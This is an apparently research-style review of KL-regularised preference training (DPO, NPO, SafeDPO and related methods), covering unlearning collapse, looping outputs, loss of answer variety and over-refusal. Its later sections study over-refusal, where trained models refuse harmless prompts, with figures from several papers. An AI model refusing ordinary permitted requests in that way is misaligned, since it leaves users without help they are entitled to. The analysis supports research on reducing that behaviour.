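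The experiments compared gradient ascent with NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors, using Llama-2-7B-chat. Under gradient ascent, KL from the reference grew very large, while under NPO it levelled off at a moderate value. When the task was to forget 10 percent of the authors, only NPO with an added supervised loss on the remaining data both forgot successfully and kept most of the model's general ability. NPO's reference-based weight therefore slowed the collapse but was not enough by itself to preserve the model's abilities. Models trained using DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer tended to give that answer to common-knowledge questions too, even though DPO also uses a reference model.

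Several of NPO's developers later criticised its reference term. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, point out that training starts from the reference, so nearly every weight is close to 1 at first and NPO behaves much like gradient ascent when it can do the most damage. NPO also lowers each answer's probability relative to its starting value, so weakly memorised answers get pushed down further than necessary, while strongly memorised ones may not fall far enough.

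SimNPO replaces NPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does for DPO. The weight on the forgetting update then fades as the tokens become unlikely, regardless of their probability under the reference. On the TOFU benchmark, with 5 percent of the authors to be forgotten, SimNPO scored 0.99 on forgetting and 0.58 on general ability, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. Gradient ascent scored zero on general ability, and the model before unlearning scored 0.62. Some of NPO's answers also repeated text. The fading weight thus seems to be what slows the collapse, and a reference is one way to decide when it should fade. Deleting the reference from NPO without replacing the log-ratio would not work, because the weight would then never fade.

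### A flaw inherited from the reference

Breakdown can also begin before preference training. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025), a study unrelated to NPO, applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and an AI judge later chooses between pairs of answers.

The model first learned to follow instructions. It then answered harmful questions, revised its answers and trained on about 10,000 of the revisions. The resulting SFT model wrote two new answers to each harmful question, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful one. DPO then trained the model on about 5,000 of these pairs. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71 to 42 percent, a relative drop of 40.8 percent. The average score on MT-Bench, Zhang's measure of helpfulness, fell from 6.05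 to 5.46, or 9.8 percent. Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversations, where the score dropped by 19 percent. These figures compare the final model with the instruction-tuned model, so they combine the effects of training on the revisions and of DPO.

Some of the final model's answers never properly ended and kept offering further help and wishing the user a great day, with a smiley each time. Zhang attributed this to the supervised stage, where many of the revised answers contained repeated emojis that the model had apparently learned to imitate. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang did not retrain on cleaned revisions or report how often the SFT model looped before DPO. Zhang also suggests that larger models would have avoided the problem, but tested only one model size.

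If the SFT model did loop, the objective behind DPO would not have penalized the loops. At the optimum, the odds between two answers differ from the reference model's only if the answers' rewards differ. GPT-4o judged harmlessness, and a refusal is equally harmless with or without a loop at the end. If the reference ends 30 percent of its refusals in a loop, so does the optimal model, at any β.

Loops can even become more common overall. Suppose the reference refuses 40 percent of the time and loops in 30 percent of its refusals but only 10 percent of its other answers, so it loops in 18 percent of answers overall. If DPO raises the refusal rate to 95 percent and leaves both loop rates unchanged, the overall rate rises to 29 percent, although no label favoured loops. The KL from the reference would rise because of the additional refusals, but not because many of them loop.

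The penalty would be easy to overcome if the labels favored refusals without loops. Removing the loops from those refusals moves the model log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, from the reference on refusals, a penalty of 0.036 reward points at β = 0.1. If the judge's preferences implied a reward half a point lower for looping refusals, their share at the optimum would fall from 30 percent to about 0.3 percent. The training data would need pairs in which a clean answer is preferred to a looping one. Zhang proposes removing repeated emojis and other noise from the revisions before the supervised stage, which would keep the flaw out of the reference.

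## Loss of variety among good answers

The rule that allows looping refusals to persist also applies to good answers. At the KL-constrained optimum, good answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions, but if one answer's reward is higher than another's by d, its odds over the other are exp(d/β) times what they were in the reference model. A model can therefore lose most of its variety even if training reaches this optimum exactly.

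### Variety at the exact optimum

Suppose a prompt has four good answers whose rewards differ only slightly:

| | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.99997 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00003 |
| Answer C | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Answer D | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
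| Entropy (nats) | | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| Effective number of answers | | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

A reward lead of 0.1 means people prefer A to B in only 52.5 percent of comparisons. The reference gives A 1.3 times as often as B, but the optimum at β = 0.1 gives A 3.6 times as often. At β = 0.01, the optimum gives A almost every time. C and D have the same reward, so C stays twice as likely as D at every β.

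The penalty does little to prevent this loss of variety. At β = 0.1, the optimum lies 0.25 nats from the reference, which gives a penalty of 0.025 reward points, while the average reward rises by 0.055.

A small enough KL protects variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. In the example it rises from 0.30 in the reference to 0.57 at β = 0.1. They prove that the collision probabilities of two models differ by at most the square root of the KL between them. This bound holds for both directions of KL because the proof uses a symmetric distance. A KL of 0.01 nats limits the change to 0.1, but at one nat or more the bound rules nothing out, because no probability can change by more than one. The DPO models that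 Song and colleagues trained had KLs far above one nat.

### What the penalty preserves

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same formula for the optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as evidence and the optimum as the updated belief. Without the KL penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring texts, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the target is a whole distribution, which in their view explains why fine-tuned models keep their original fluency and diversity.

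Their argument works best when the reward only separates acceptable from unacceptable text. If a rule forbids cursing, the updated model never curses, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. Similarly, a reward that gave every refusal of a harmful request the same score would leave the wording of refusals as varied as it was in the reference model.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasise the effect of differences in reward. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning, a reward lead of 0.1 makes an answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely under the reference. If rewards are equal, an answer that was rare in the reference stays rare relative to the others. The optimum therefore often has a single mode, which more compute or a better optimiser would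 not change.

Switching to the forward KL doesn't remove the problem. The optimum then becomes

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, this gives A a probability of 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.96 at β = 0.01. The forward KL is gentler than the reverse KL, especially at small β, but it also concentrates the output on A.

A larger β doesn't always give more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues describe two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the reference gives the better answer about one-seventh as often as the other. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. A larger β favours the common answer, and a smaller β favours the better one.

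In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B received the same reward for writing "1" or "2". Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. With equal rewards, the formula's optimum would keep the base model's ratio of the two numbers, so unless the base model almost never wrote "2", random drift during training probably contributed to the collapse.

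In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe "preference collapse", in which minority preferences all but disappear, as the extreme case of a bias that comes from KL regularisation. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one answer and 40 percent the other, and the reference gives each answer half the time. At β = 1 the optimal model matches the 60–40 split, but at β = 0.1 it gives the majority's answer 98 percent of the time. The reference can also distort the result at β = 1. If it gives the majority's answer 90 percent of the time, the optimal model gives it 93 percent.

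*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the opposite position and presents a proof that KL and entropy regularisation prevent mode collapse, but the proof shows only that every answer keeps a probability above zero. Answer D meets this condition at β = 0.01, although the model would give it about once in two billion samples.

Much of this disagreement is about the standard of comparison. Korbak and colleagues compare the optimum with the result of training without the penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues compare it with a model that gives all good answers often, and Xiao and colleagues compare it with the distribution of human preferences. All of them can accept that the penalty works against concentration and that maximising reward causes it, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues. The penalty preserves variety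 among good answers only if their rewards differ little relative to β.

This loss of variety also differs from likelihood displacement. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. Displacement is a failure to reach the target, whereas variety is lost here because the target itself is narrow, so better coverage would not help.

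### Why equally good answers may get unequal rewards

Annotators may create reward gaps between equally good answers. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to favour answers with high probability under base models, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose this typicality bias adds 0.1 · log π_ref(y) to each answer's reward. At β = 0.1, the optimal probabilities of equally good answers are then proportional to the square of their reference probabilities, so an answer that was four times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the bias is in the annotators' preferences.

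DPO can further widen the gaps between good answers. People who choose answer A over answer B 52.5 percent of the time are almost indifferent, but a dataset with one label per pair records a clear win for one answer. The DPO loss then sets no finite limit on the margin between the two.

### Measurements by training stage

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety in instruction-following. Newer studies can examine each training stage separately because developers now release a checkpoint after each one.

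Karouzos and colleagues tested both the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B and its ordinary chat version, Instruct, on 15 tasks. For each version, they calculated the average distance in meaning between its answers to the same prompt.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, drew ten answers per prompt from each training stage of the older OLMo 2 7B. A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, then processed the answers in sequence. If the answers are similar, Qwen can easily predict the last one from the other nine. The variety score multiplies the information the last answer adds, in bits per byte, by a measure of plausibility, so that random text does not count as variety. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 for the OLMo base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning.

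The table gives all changes as percentages of the base model's variety, except in the last column, which compares the DPO model with the SFT model:

| Model and test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end | Lost in DPO, relative to the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 reasoning, 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | 11 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 | 37 |
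| OLMo 2, AlpacaFarm | −32 | −9 | −1 | 58 | 13 |
| OLMo 2, NoveltyBench | −23 | −12 | −2 | 63 | 15 |

SFT removed the most variety in every row. The last column best shows what the reference term in DPO preserves, since the SFT model is normally the reference. DPO lowered variety in all four cases, by 11 to 37 percent. The two studies use different scales, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

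The Instruct model's SFT stage started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint and used data from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety, but DPO then removed much of it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had less effect on the reasoning model because both answers in a pair were already close to its usual output, which would make the gradients small. That explanation is doubtful because the answers came from two Qwen models, not from the model in training, and every DPO pair starts with the same weight of one half. The two versions also used different preference pairs, which may account for some of the difference in DPO's effect.

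Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are not worth preserving. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the calculation using only correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, 83 percent of the drop in variety remained. The figure was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics and below 10 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

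The loss of variety was large for stories, which have no single correct answer. The Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of different stories in a sample, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 for samples of 16. A judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, but a user who asked for several stories would get very similar ones.

Models trained without a KL penalty can keep most of their variety. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no SFT, DPO or KL penalty. These kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average, but solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for the reasoning model. They may have kept their variety partly because training had changed them less.

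Both studies have limits. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely answers even more likely, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. Khoriaty and colleagues capped answers at 100 tokens and dropped 111 of 300 prompts because some answers were too short to compare. In one of their own checks, a set of scrambled answers also scored higher than a coherent set. But on the OLMo 2 data, their score agreed with older measures of wording and meaning.

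This evidence comes from general preference training, not from refusals. The closest test is PRISM, a collection of conversations on values and contested topics, where the reasoning model lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. Declining harmful requests in the same words each time would do little damage, but giving a single stock answer to a contested question could do more, because users might not learn that other views exist.

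### Remedies aimed at variety

f-DPO, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the reverse KL in DPO's objective with another divergence from the same mathematical family. With the forward KL, the derivation of DPO gives a different implicit reward, −β · π_ref(y)/π(y). Suppose β = 0.1 and the preferred answer's probability stays the same. To reach a margin of 1, the rejected answer must become 11 times less likely, compared with 22,000 times in DPO. A rejected answer that was nearly as good as the preferred one would therefore keep much more of its probability. Raheja and Pochhi summarise the finding of Wang and colleagues as a trade-off, in which some divergences favour the best answers and others cover more of the good ones.

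Another approach splits the KL penalty into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) − average of log π_ref(y),

where H is the entropy and the average runs over the trained model's answers. The second part, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference finds unlikely. In standard training, β weights both parts. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the entropy its own weight, α, and call the method Soft Preference Learning. The optimum is then proportional to

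π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

When α = β, this is the usual optimum. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the four answers in the example have probabilities of 0.51, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.09, and the entropy rises from 0.79 to 1.19 nats. Raising α is like raising the sampling temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens.

The method also has a version that trains directly on pairs. Solving the optimum for the reward, as in DPO, gives the loss

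−log σ(α · Δ − β · Δ_ref),

where Δ and Δ_ref are again the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss contains no measurement of entropy on generated text, so it has the same blind spot for answers outside the pairs as DPO.

At α = 1, the model's answers match the distribution of human preferences, apart from the influence of the reference. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1. They point out that some disagreement is error, in which case a lower temperature acts like a majority vote. In the dialogue data they used, raters disagreed in 37 percent of cases.

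Another reason to avoid a high α in safety training is that the entropy bonus rewards variety in decisions as well as in wording. If annotators prefer refusal to compliance in 73 percent of comparisons on a harmful prompt, a model that matched those preferences would comply 27 percent of the time. Developers would usually want the model to refuse consistently but vary how it refuses.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more selective method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks the answer with the highest reference probability among those at or above a quality threshold, then adjusts the rewards of the other good answers so that all the good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With a threshold of 0.8 in the example, D's reward would rise from 0.8 to 1.14 at β = 0.1, and each answer would have a probability of 25 percent. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards,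 so a suitable threshold could protect varied refusals without encouraging compliance.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA in reinforcement learning, not with DPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to creative questions:

| Training | Functionally different answers | Average distance in meaning | Reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
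| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| RLOO, a standard algorithm | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA with forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

MARA increased the reward and the number of different answers, but it did not restore the distance in meaning between answers. The counts have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version clearly produced more different answers than RLOO.

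Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the same loss but chooses preference pairs differently. From a pool of sampled answers, it takes a rare, high-quality answer as preferred and a common, low-quality answer as rejected. This works against the typicality bias, because unusual answers win more comparisons than they would on quality alone. The method depends heavily on the quality score, since some answers are rare because they are bad.

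Changing SFT may have more effect than any of these methods, because SFT removed most of the variety in the Olmo models. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to take SFT answers from several different models instead of one or two. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human responses to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the models had typical collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level.

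## Does the constraint stop over-refusal?

The KL-constrained optimum can over-refuse for the same reason that it can lose variety. Differences in reward are divided by β, so when β is small, even a small difference causes a large change in the odds of one answer over another. On a harmless prompt, the answer that becomes more likely may be a refusal.

### A small reward error at the optimum

Suppose the reference refuses a harmless prompt 2 percent of the time, and training gives refusal an unintended reward advantage of 0.5 over a helpful answer. Cautious annotators could cause this by preferring the refusal in just 62 percent of comparisons. The advantage could also spread from other prompts. A model that learns to refuse questions about killing people may also favour refusal when asked how to kill a Python process.

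At the optimum, the odds of refusal are exp(0.5/β) times the reference's odds. For comparison, the table adds a harmful prompt that the reference refuses 30 percent of the time and on which refusal has an intended advantage of 1:

| Refusal rate | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 2% | 3% | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Harmful prompt | 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% | 99.99% |

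At β = 0.1, a common default, the model refuses the harmless prompt three times out of four. At β = 0.5, it refuses that prompt only 5 percent of the time but still complies with the harmful one about a quarter of the time.

A larger β reduces both wanted and unwanted refusals because KL divergence depends only on the two models' probabilities. Raising the refusal rate on the harmless prompt from 2 to 75 percent adds 2.39 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.24 reward points, less than the 0.37-point rise in average reward. If the reference also refused a harmful prompt only 2 percent of the time, raising that rate to 75 percent would incur the same penalty, even though developers want that change.

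The calculation also favours DPO by assuming that the harmless prompt appears in the training data. If it does not, the refusal rate on that prompt depends on how the network generalises from harmful prompts.

### Refusal training in five Arabic-capable models

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models that handle Arabic and measured their refusals of harmful and harmless prompts across successive training stages. They tested the models on AraSafe, which contains 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. A judge model, Qwen3Guard, labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

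As a diagnostic, they first ran SFT on refusals alone. The share of harmless prompts that the models refused rose within a few updates:

| Updates | ALLaM-7B | Fanar-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3% | 29.2% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 46.3% | 26.5% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 37.8% | 65.6% |
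| 30 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 94.9% |

Three models refused more than 80 percent of harmless prompts by the tenth update, and both Qwen models did by the thirtieth. Each update used 32 examples, so 320 refusals were enough to make Llama refuse nearly every harmless prompt.

Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers prevented this. Zbib and colleagues tried mixtures with 5 to 30 percent refusals. For each model, they selected the run that refused the fewest harmless prompts while still refusing about 90 percent of the harmful ones. The selected mixture contained 5 percent refusals for four models and 20 percent for Fanar. The selected runs refused 14.0 to 22.6 percent of the harmless prompts.

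For some models, stopping early would have worked almost as well as mixing in harmless examples. After ten updates on refusals alone, Qwen 7B refused 18.4 percent of harmless prompts and 92.0 percent of harmful ones, compared with 18.6 and 92.4 percent for its selected mixture. Five updates later, it refused 38.6 percent of harmless prompts, so the harmless examples mainly kept the result stable over a full pass through the data. For ALLaM, they also reduced over-refusal at the same 92.3 percent refusal of harmful prompts, from 30.0 percent of harmless prompts without the mixture to 16.5 percent with it.

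### The same DPO recipe with opposite results

After SFT, Zbib and colleagues ran DPO on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. In every harmful pair, a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer. They built the harmless pairs in two ways:

- Helpful–helpful pairs rank one helpful answer above another.
- Helpful–refusal pairs rank a helpful answer above a refusal.

Preference pairs that compare two helpful answers should affect over-refusal differently from pairs that compare a helpful answer with a refusal. The first kind sets the odds between the two helpful answers but doesn't constrain the total probability of refusing. Training on the second kind directly lowers the odds of a refusal relative to the helpful answer in the pair.

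The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts refused:

| Model | Original | After mixed SFT | DPO, helpful–helpful | DPO, helpful–refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
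| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.8 / 90.5 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

After DPO, Llama refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, while both Qwen models refused fewer of each. ALLaM refused fewer harmful prompts and about as many harmless ones as before. Fanar refused twice as many harmless prompts, but Zbib and colleagues measured it only with the helpful–helpful pairs and estimated its other result from the remaining models.

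The type of harmless pair made little difference. Replacing helpful–helpful pairs with helpful–refusal pairs lowered refusals of harmless prompts by about one point in ALLaM and Qwen 7B, left them unchanged in Qwen 3B and raised them by three points in Llama. The harmless pairs came from a general preference collection, which may explain this. If the models already answered nearly all of those prompts, making refusals there even rarer would change little on sensitive ones. The reference term also does not steer training towards the useful prompts, since every pair starts with the same weight.

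The drop in refusals of harmful prompts in ALLaM and the Qwen models is also unexpected, because half of the pairs rewarded such refusals. Conflict between harmful and harmless pairs may be one cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the drop also occurred with helpful–helpful pairs, which contain no refusals.

One Llama run, trained on helpful–helpful pairs from a file that listed the harmful pairs first, refused 74.8 percent of harmless prompts and 89.3 percent of harmful ones. Runs on the same pairs in two other file orders refused 28.3 and 29.5 percent of harmless prompts. Zbib and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the order, because their software reshuffled the data by default and they ran each version only once. Still, the runs show that the same loss, data and β can produce very different refusal rates.

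An explicit KL penalty might not have prevented that result. Raising the average refusal rate on harmless prompts from 22.0 to 74.8 percent requires an average reverse KL of at least 0.63 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of only 0.06 reward points. Llama's ordinary rise, from 22.0 to 31.3 percent, requires 0.02 nats.

### Why the Arabic study does not isolate the constraint

Harmless examples in the training data are enough to explain why the study's DPO runs avoided blanket refusal while some SFT runs collapsed into it. The collapsed SFT runs had no reference, but they also had no harmless examples and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times that of the DPO runs. SFT with harmless examples avoided blanket refusal at that learning rate, even without a reference.

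The appendix gives β = 0.1 for all the DPO runs. It does not name the reference model, which was probably the SFT model, since DPO followed SFT. Zbib and colleagues did not vary β, train without a reference, or measure KL. They aimed to find good settings for each model, and they conclude that DPO is a trade-off to test case by case.

The refusal rates are also approximate. In an audit of 300 answers, Qwen3Guard's labels matched the human labels 88.7 percent of the time. On a balanced subset of those answers, it labeled 16.7 percent of responses to harmless prompts as refusals, while people labeled 23.3 percent as refusals. Among the audited answers to harmful prompts, 44 were not effective refusals. Only 25 of these were harmful, and the rest were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections.

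### SafeDPO and the weight of safety labels

Safety datasets often contain two judgments for each pair, one about which answer is more helpful and one about whether each answer is safe. These can conflict, as when a detailed answer to a harmful question is more helpful than a refusal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, resolve such conflicts before training:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
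- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other one is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so that the safe answer becomes the preferred one.
- If both answers are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

Training then uses the DPO loss with one addition. For pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, SafeDPO subtracts an offset Δ from the margin:

−log σ(margin − Δ).

The main experiments used Δ = 10 and β = 0.1. A safe–unsafe pair therefore starts with a weight of almost 1, compared with one half under DPO. The pair's weight falls to one half only when the margin reaches 10, that is, when the log-odds have shifted by 100 nats. DPO's weight after the same shift would be about 0.00005.

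Kim and colleagues derive the method from an objective that keeps the KL penalty but forbids unsafe answers completely. They prove that the offset does not change the optimum. A safe answer always beats an unsafe one in the reordered data, so the loss is lowest at an infinite margin with or without the offset. In a finite training run, though, the offset keeps the gradients from safe–unsafe pairs large for much longer.

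They compared SafeDPO with three versions of ordinary DPO on XSTest. All four started from the same SFT model, used it as the reference and had the same β, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The table also includes SafeRLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with separate models for helpfulness and harm:

| Method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Unsafe prompts answered safely |
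|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels, only pairs with a safe preferred answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO answered every unsafe prompt safely but refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, while DPO on harmlessness labels refused 10. With the reference and β fixed, over-refusal ranged from zero to 12.4 percent depending on the labels and the offset. Among these studies, this is the clearest evidence that the reference and β alone don't determine how much a model over-refuses.

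Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict constraint, which may make a model cautious when a harmless prompt resembles an unsafe one. That would be an effect of how the model generalises rather than of the objective itself. When every plausible answer to a harmless prompt is safe, the ban on unsafe answers has no effect, and the optimum is the same as for ordinary DPO on helpfulness labels. Those labels would normally rank a helpful answer above a refusal. The over-refusal therefore probably comes from the strong training signal on safe–unsafe pairs, which changes parameters that the model also uses for harmless prompts.

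The XSTest comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reordering from that of the offset. On the dataset's test prompts, SafeDPO without an offset was already about as safe as SafeRLHF, so a smaller Δ might give most of the safety with fewer refusals. Kim and colleagues tested several values of Δ but report over-refusal only at 10. They also don't report how often the SFT model refused the safe prompts. That model probably rarely refused them, since human raters judged only 43 percent of its answers to the dataset's test questions safe.

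### Trusting the model's own margins

Preference labels are sometimes wrong, and some methods reduce the influence of pairs that look mislabelled. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the DPO margin to find these pairs. A pair with a margin of −2 has a loss of 2.13 under its recorded label but only 0.13 under the opposite label. After the first 30 percent of training, CompassDPO mixes the opposite label's loss into the loss for a few such pairs in each batch. It also softly caps the largest losses so that a few pairs can't dominate an update.

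Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the safety labels of PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which Kim and colleagues also used, with β = 0.1 for every method. They then measured refusals on the hard subset of OR-Bench, and every method tested there had high over-refusal. Ordinary DPO refused the fewest harmless prompts, followed by CompassDPO and then Dr.DPO, another variant designed for noisy labels. On the dataset's test prompts, however, one of the two judges found unsafe answers to 11.3 percent of prompts after DPO, compared with 2.4 percent after Dr.DPO and 1.6 percent after CompassDPO.

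CompassDPO was both safer and less prone to over-refusal than Dr.DPO, so reducing one kind of error doesn't always increase the other. It was also safer than ordinary DPO, but it refused more often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't target over-refusal, and suggest combining it with data that cover harmless but difficult requests.

CompassDPO may contribute to the extra refusals because it relies on the model's own margins. Once a model has learned to favour refusing, a pair that correctly prefers a substantive answer to a refusal can have a strongly negative margin and look like a labelling error. CompassDPO would then reduce the influence of one of the few pairs that discourage over-refusal. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one of their comparisons is consistent with it. When they removed the highest-loss pairs from each batch instead of capping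 them, unsafe answers became slightly rarer, but over-refusal rose and general quality fell.

### When the reference's refusal rate is known

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports over-refusal before and after DPO, so the trained models can be compared with their reference. The paper is about data selection. The researchers combined five safety datasets, with 259,000 pairs in total, and represented each pair by the difference between the average hidden embeddings of its two answers. Their main method, DOG-D, selects 30,000 pairs whose differences are large and point in varied directions.

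The DPO stage was ordinary, with β = 0.1 and a frozen copy of the starting instruction-tuned model as the reference. The table shows the over-refusal rate on XSTest, with partial refusals counted as half, and the average share of attacks that the model resisted on four benchmarks of harmful requests:

| Training pairs | Gemma-3-1B: over-refusal | Gemma-3-1B: attacks resisted | Llama-3.2-3B: over-refusal | Llama-3.2-3B: attacks resisted |
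|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 21.8% | 61.6% | 12.8% | 74.6% |
| All 259,000 | 25.0% | 74.4% | 16.3% | 97.7% |
| 30,000 at random | 24.4% | 69.2% | 16.0% | 81.1% |
| 30,000 chosen by DOG-D | 22.3% | 77.3% | 15.7% | 96.6% |
| 30,000 chosen by DEITA | 18.6% | 67.7% | 11.9% | 82.9% |

Training on all the pairs made Llama resist nearly every attack, while its over-refusal rate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, or about nine prompts. Every trained version of Llama and Gemma had an over-refusal rate within about five points of its reference's. Training therefore changed the models' behavior a great deal on harmful prompts but little on the harmless prompts of XSTest.

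An effective constraint would produce this result, but other causes could too. The starting models already distinguished many harmless prompts from harmful ones, and the training may only have sharpened that distinction. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and three passes through the data, so the models could have moved further.

Zhang and colleagues state that on Gemma, DOG-D refused fewer harmless prompts than every other DPO-trained model, but their table shows two that refused fewer. DEITA, which selects pairs using a language model's ratings, refused 18.6 percent, and a simpler version of their own method refused 20.6 percent. DEITA's models also resisted fewer attacks than DOG-D's, so they may refuse less in general. With only 250 prompts, gaps of a point or two between methods could be chance.

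XSTest can also miss over-refusal that appears on other test sets. Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on pairs selected by SDPO, which uses an earlier DPO run to filter out unstable examples. That model resisted almost every attack on the standard benchmarks but refused 39 percent of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. As with CompassDPO's discarded high-loss pairs, the filter may have removed examples that showed where refusing is wrong. The evidence for this is mixed, because SDPO gave the highest XSTest over-refusal on Gemma but one of the lower rates on the smaller Llama.

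### The influence of harmless pairs, the reference and β

At the optimum, the refusal rate on a harmless prompt depends on the reference's own rate, β and the reward advantage of refusal, which harmless pairs can reduce. Changing one quantity at a time in the opening example shows how much each could matter:

| Case | Refusal rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Reference refuses 2%, refusal ahead by 0.5, β = 0.1 | 75% |
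| β raised to 0.5 | 5% |
| Reference refuses 0.2% instead of 2% | 23% |
| Harmless pairs remove the advantage | 2% |
| Harmless pairs put the helpful answer ahead by 0.5 | 0.01% |

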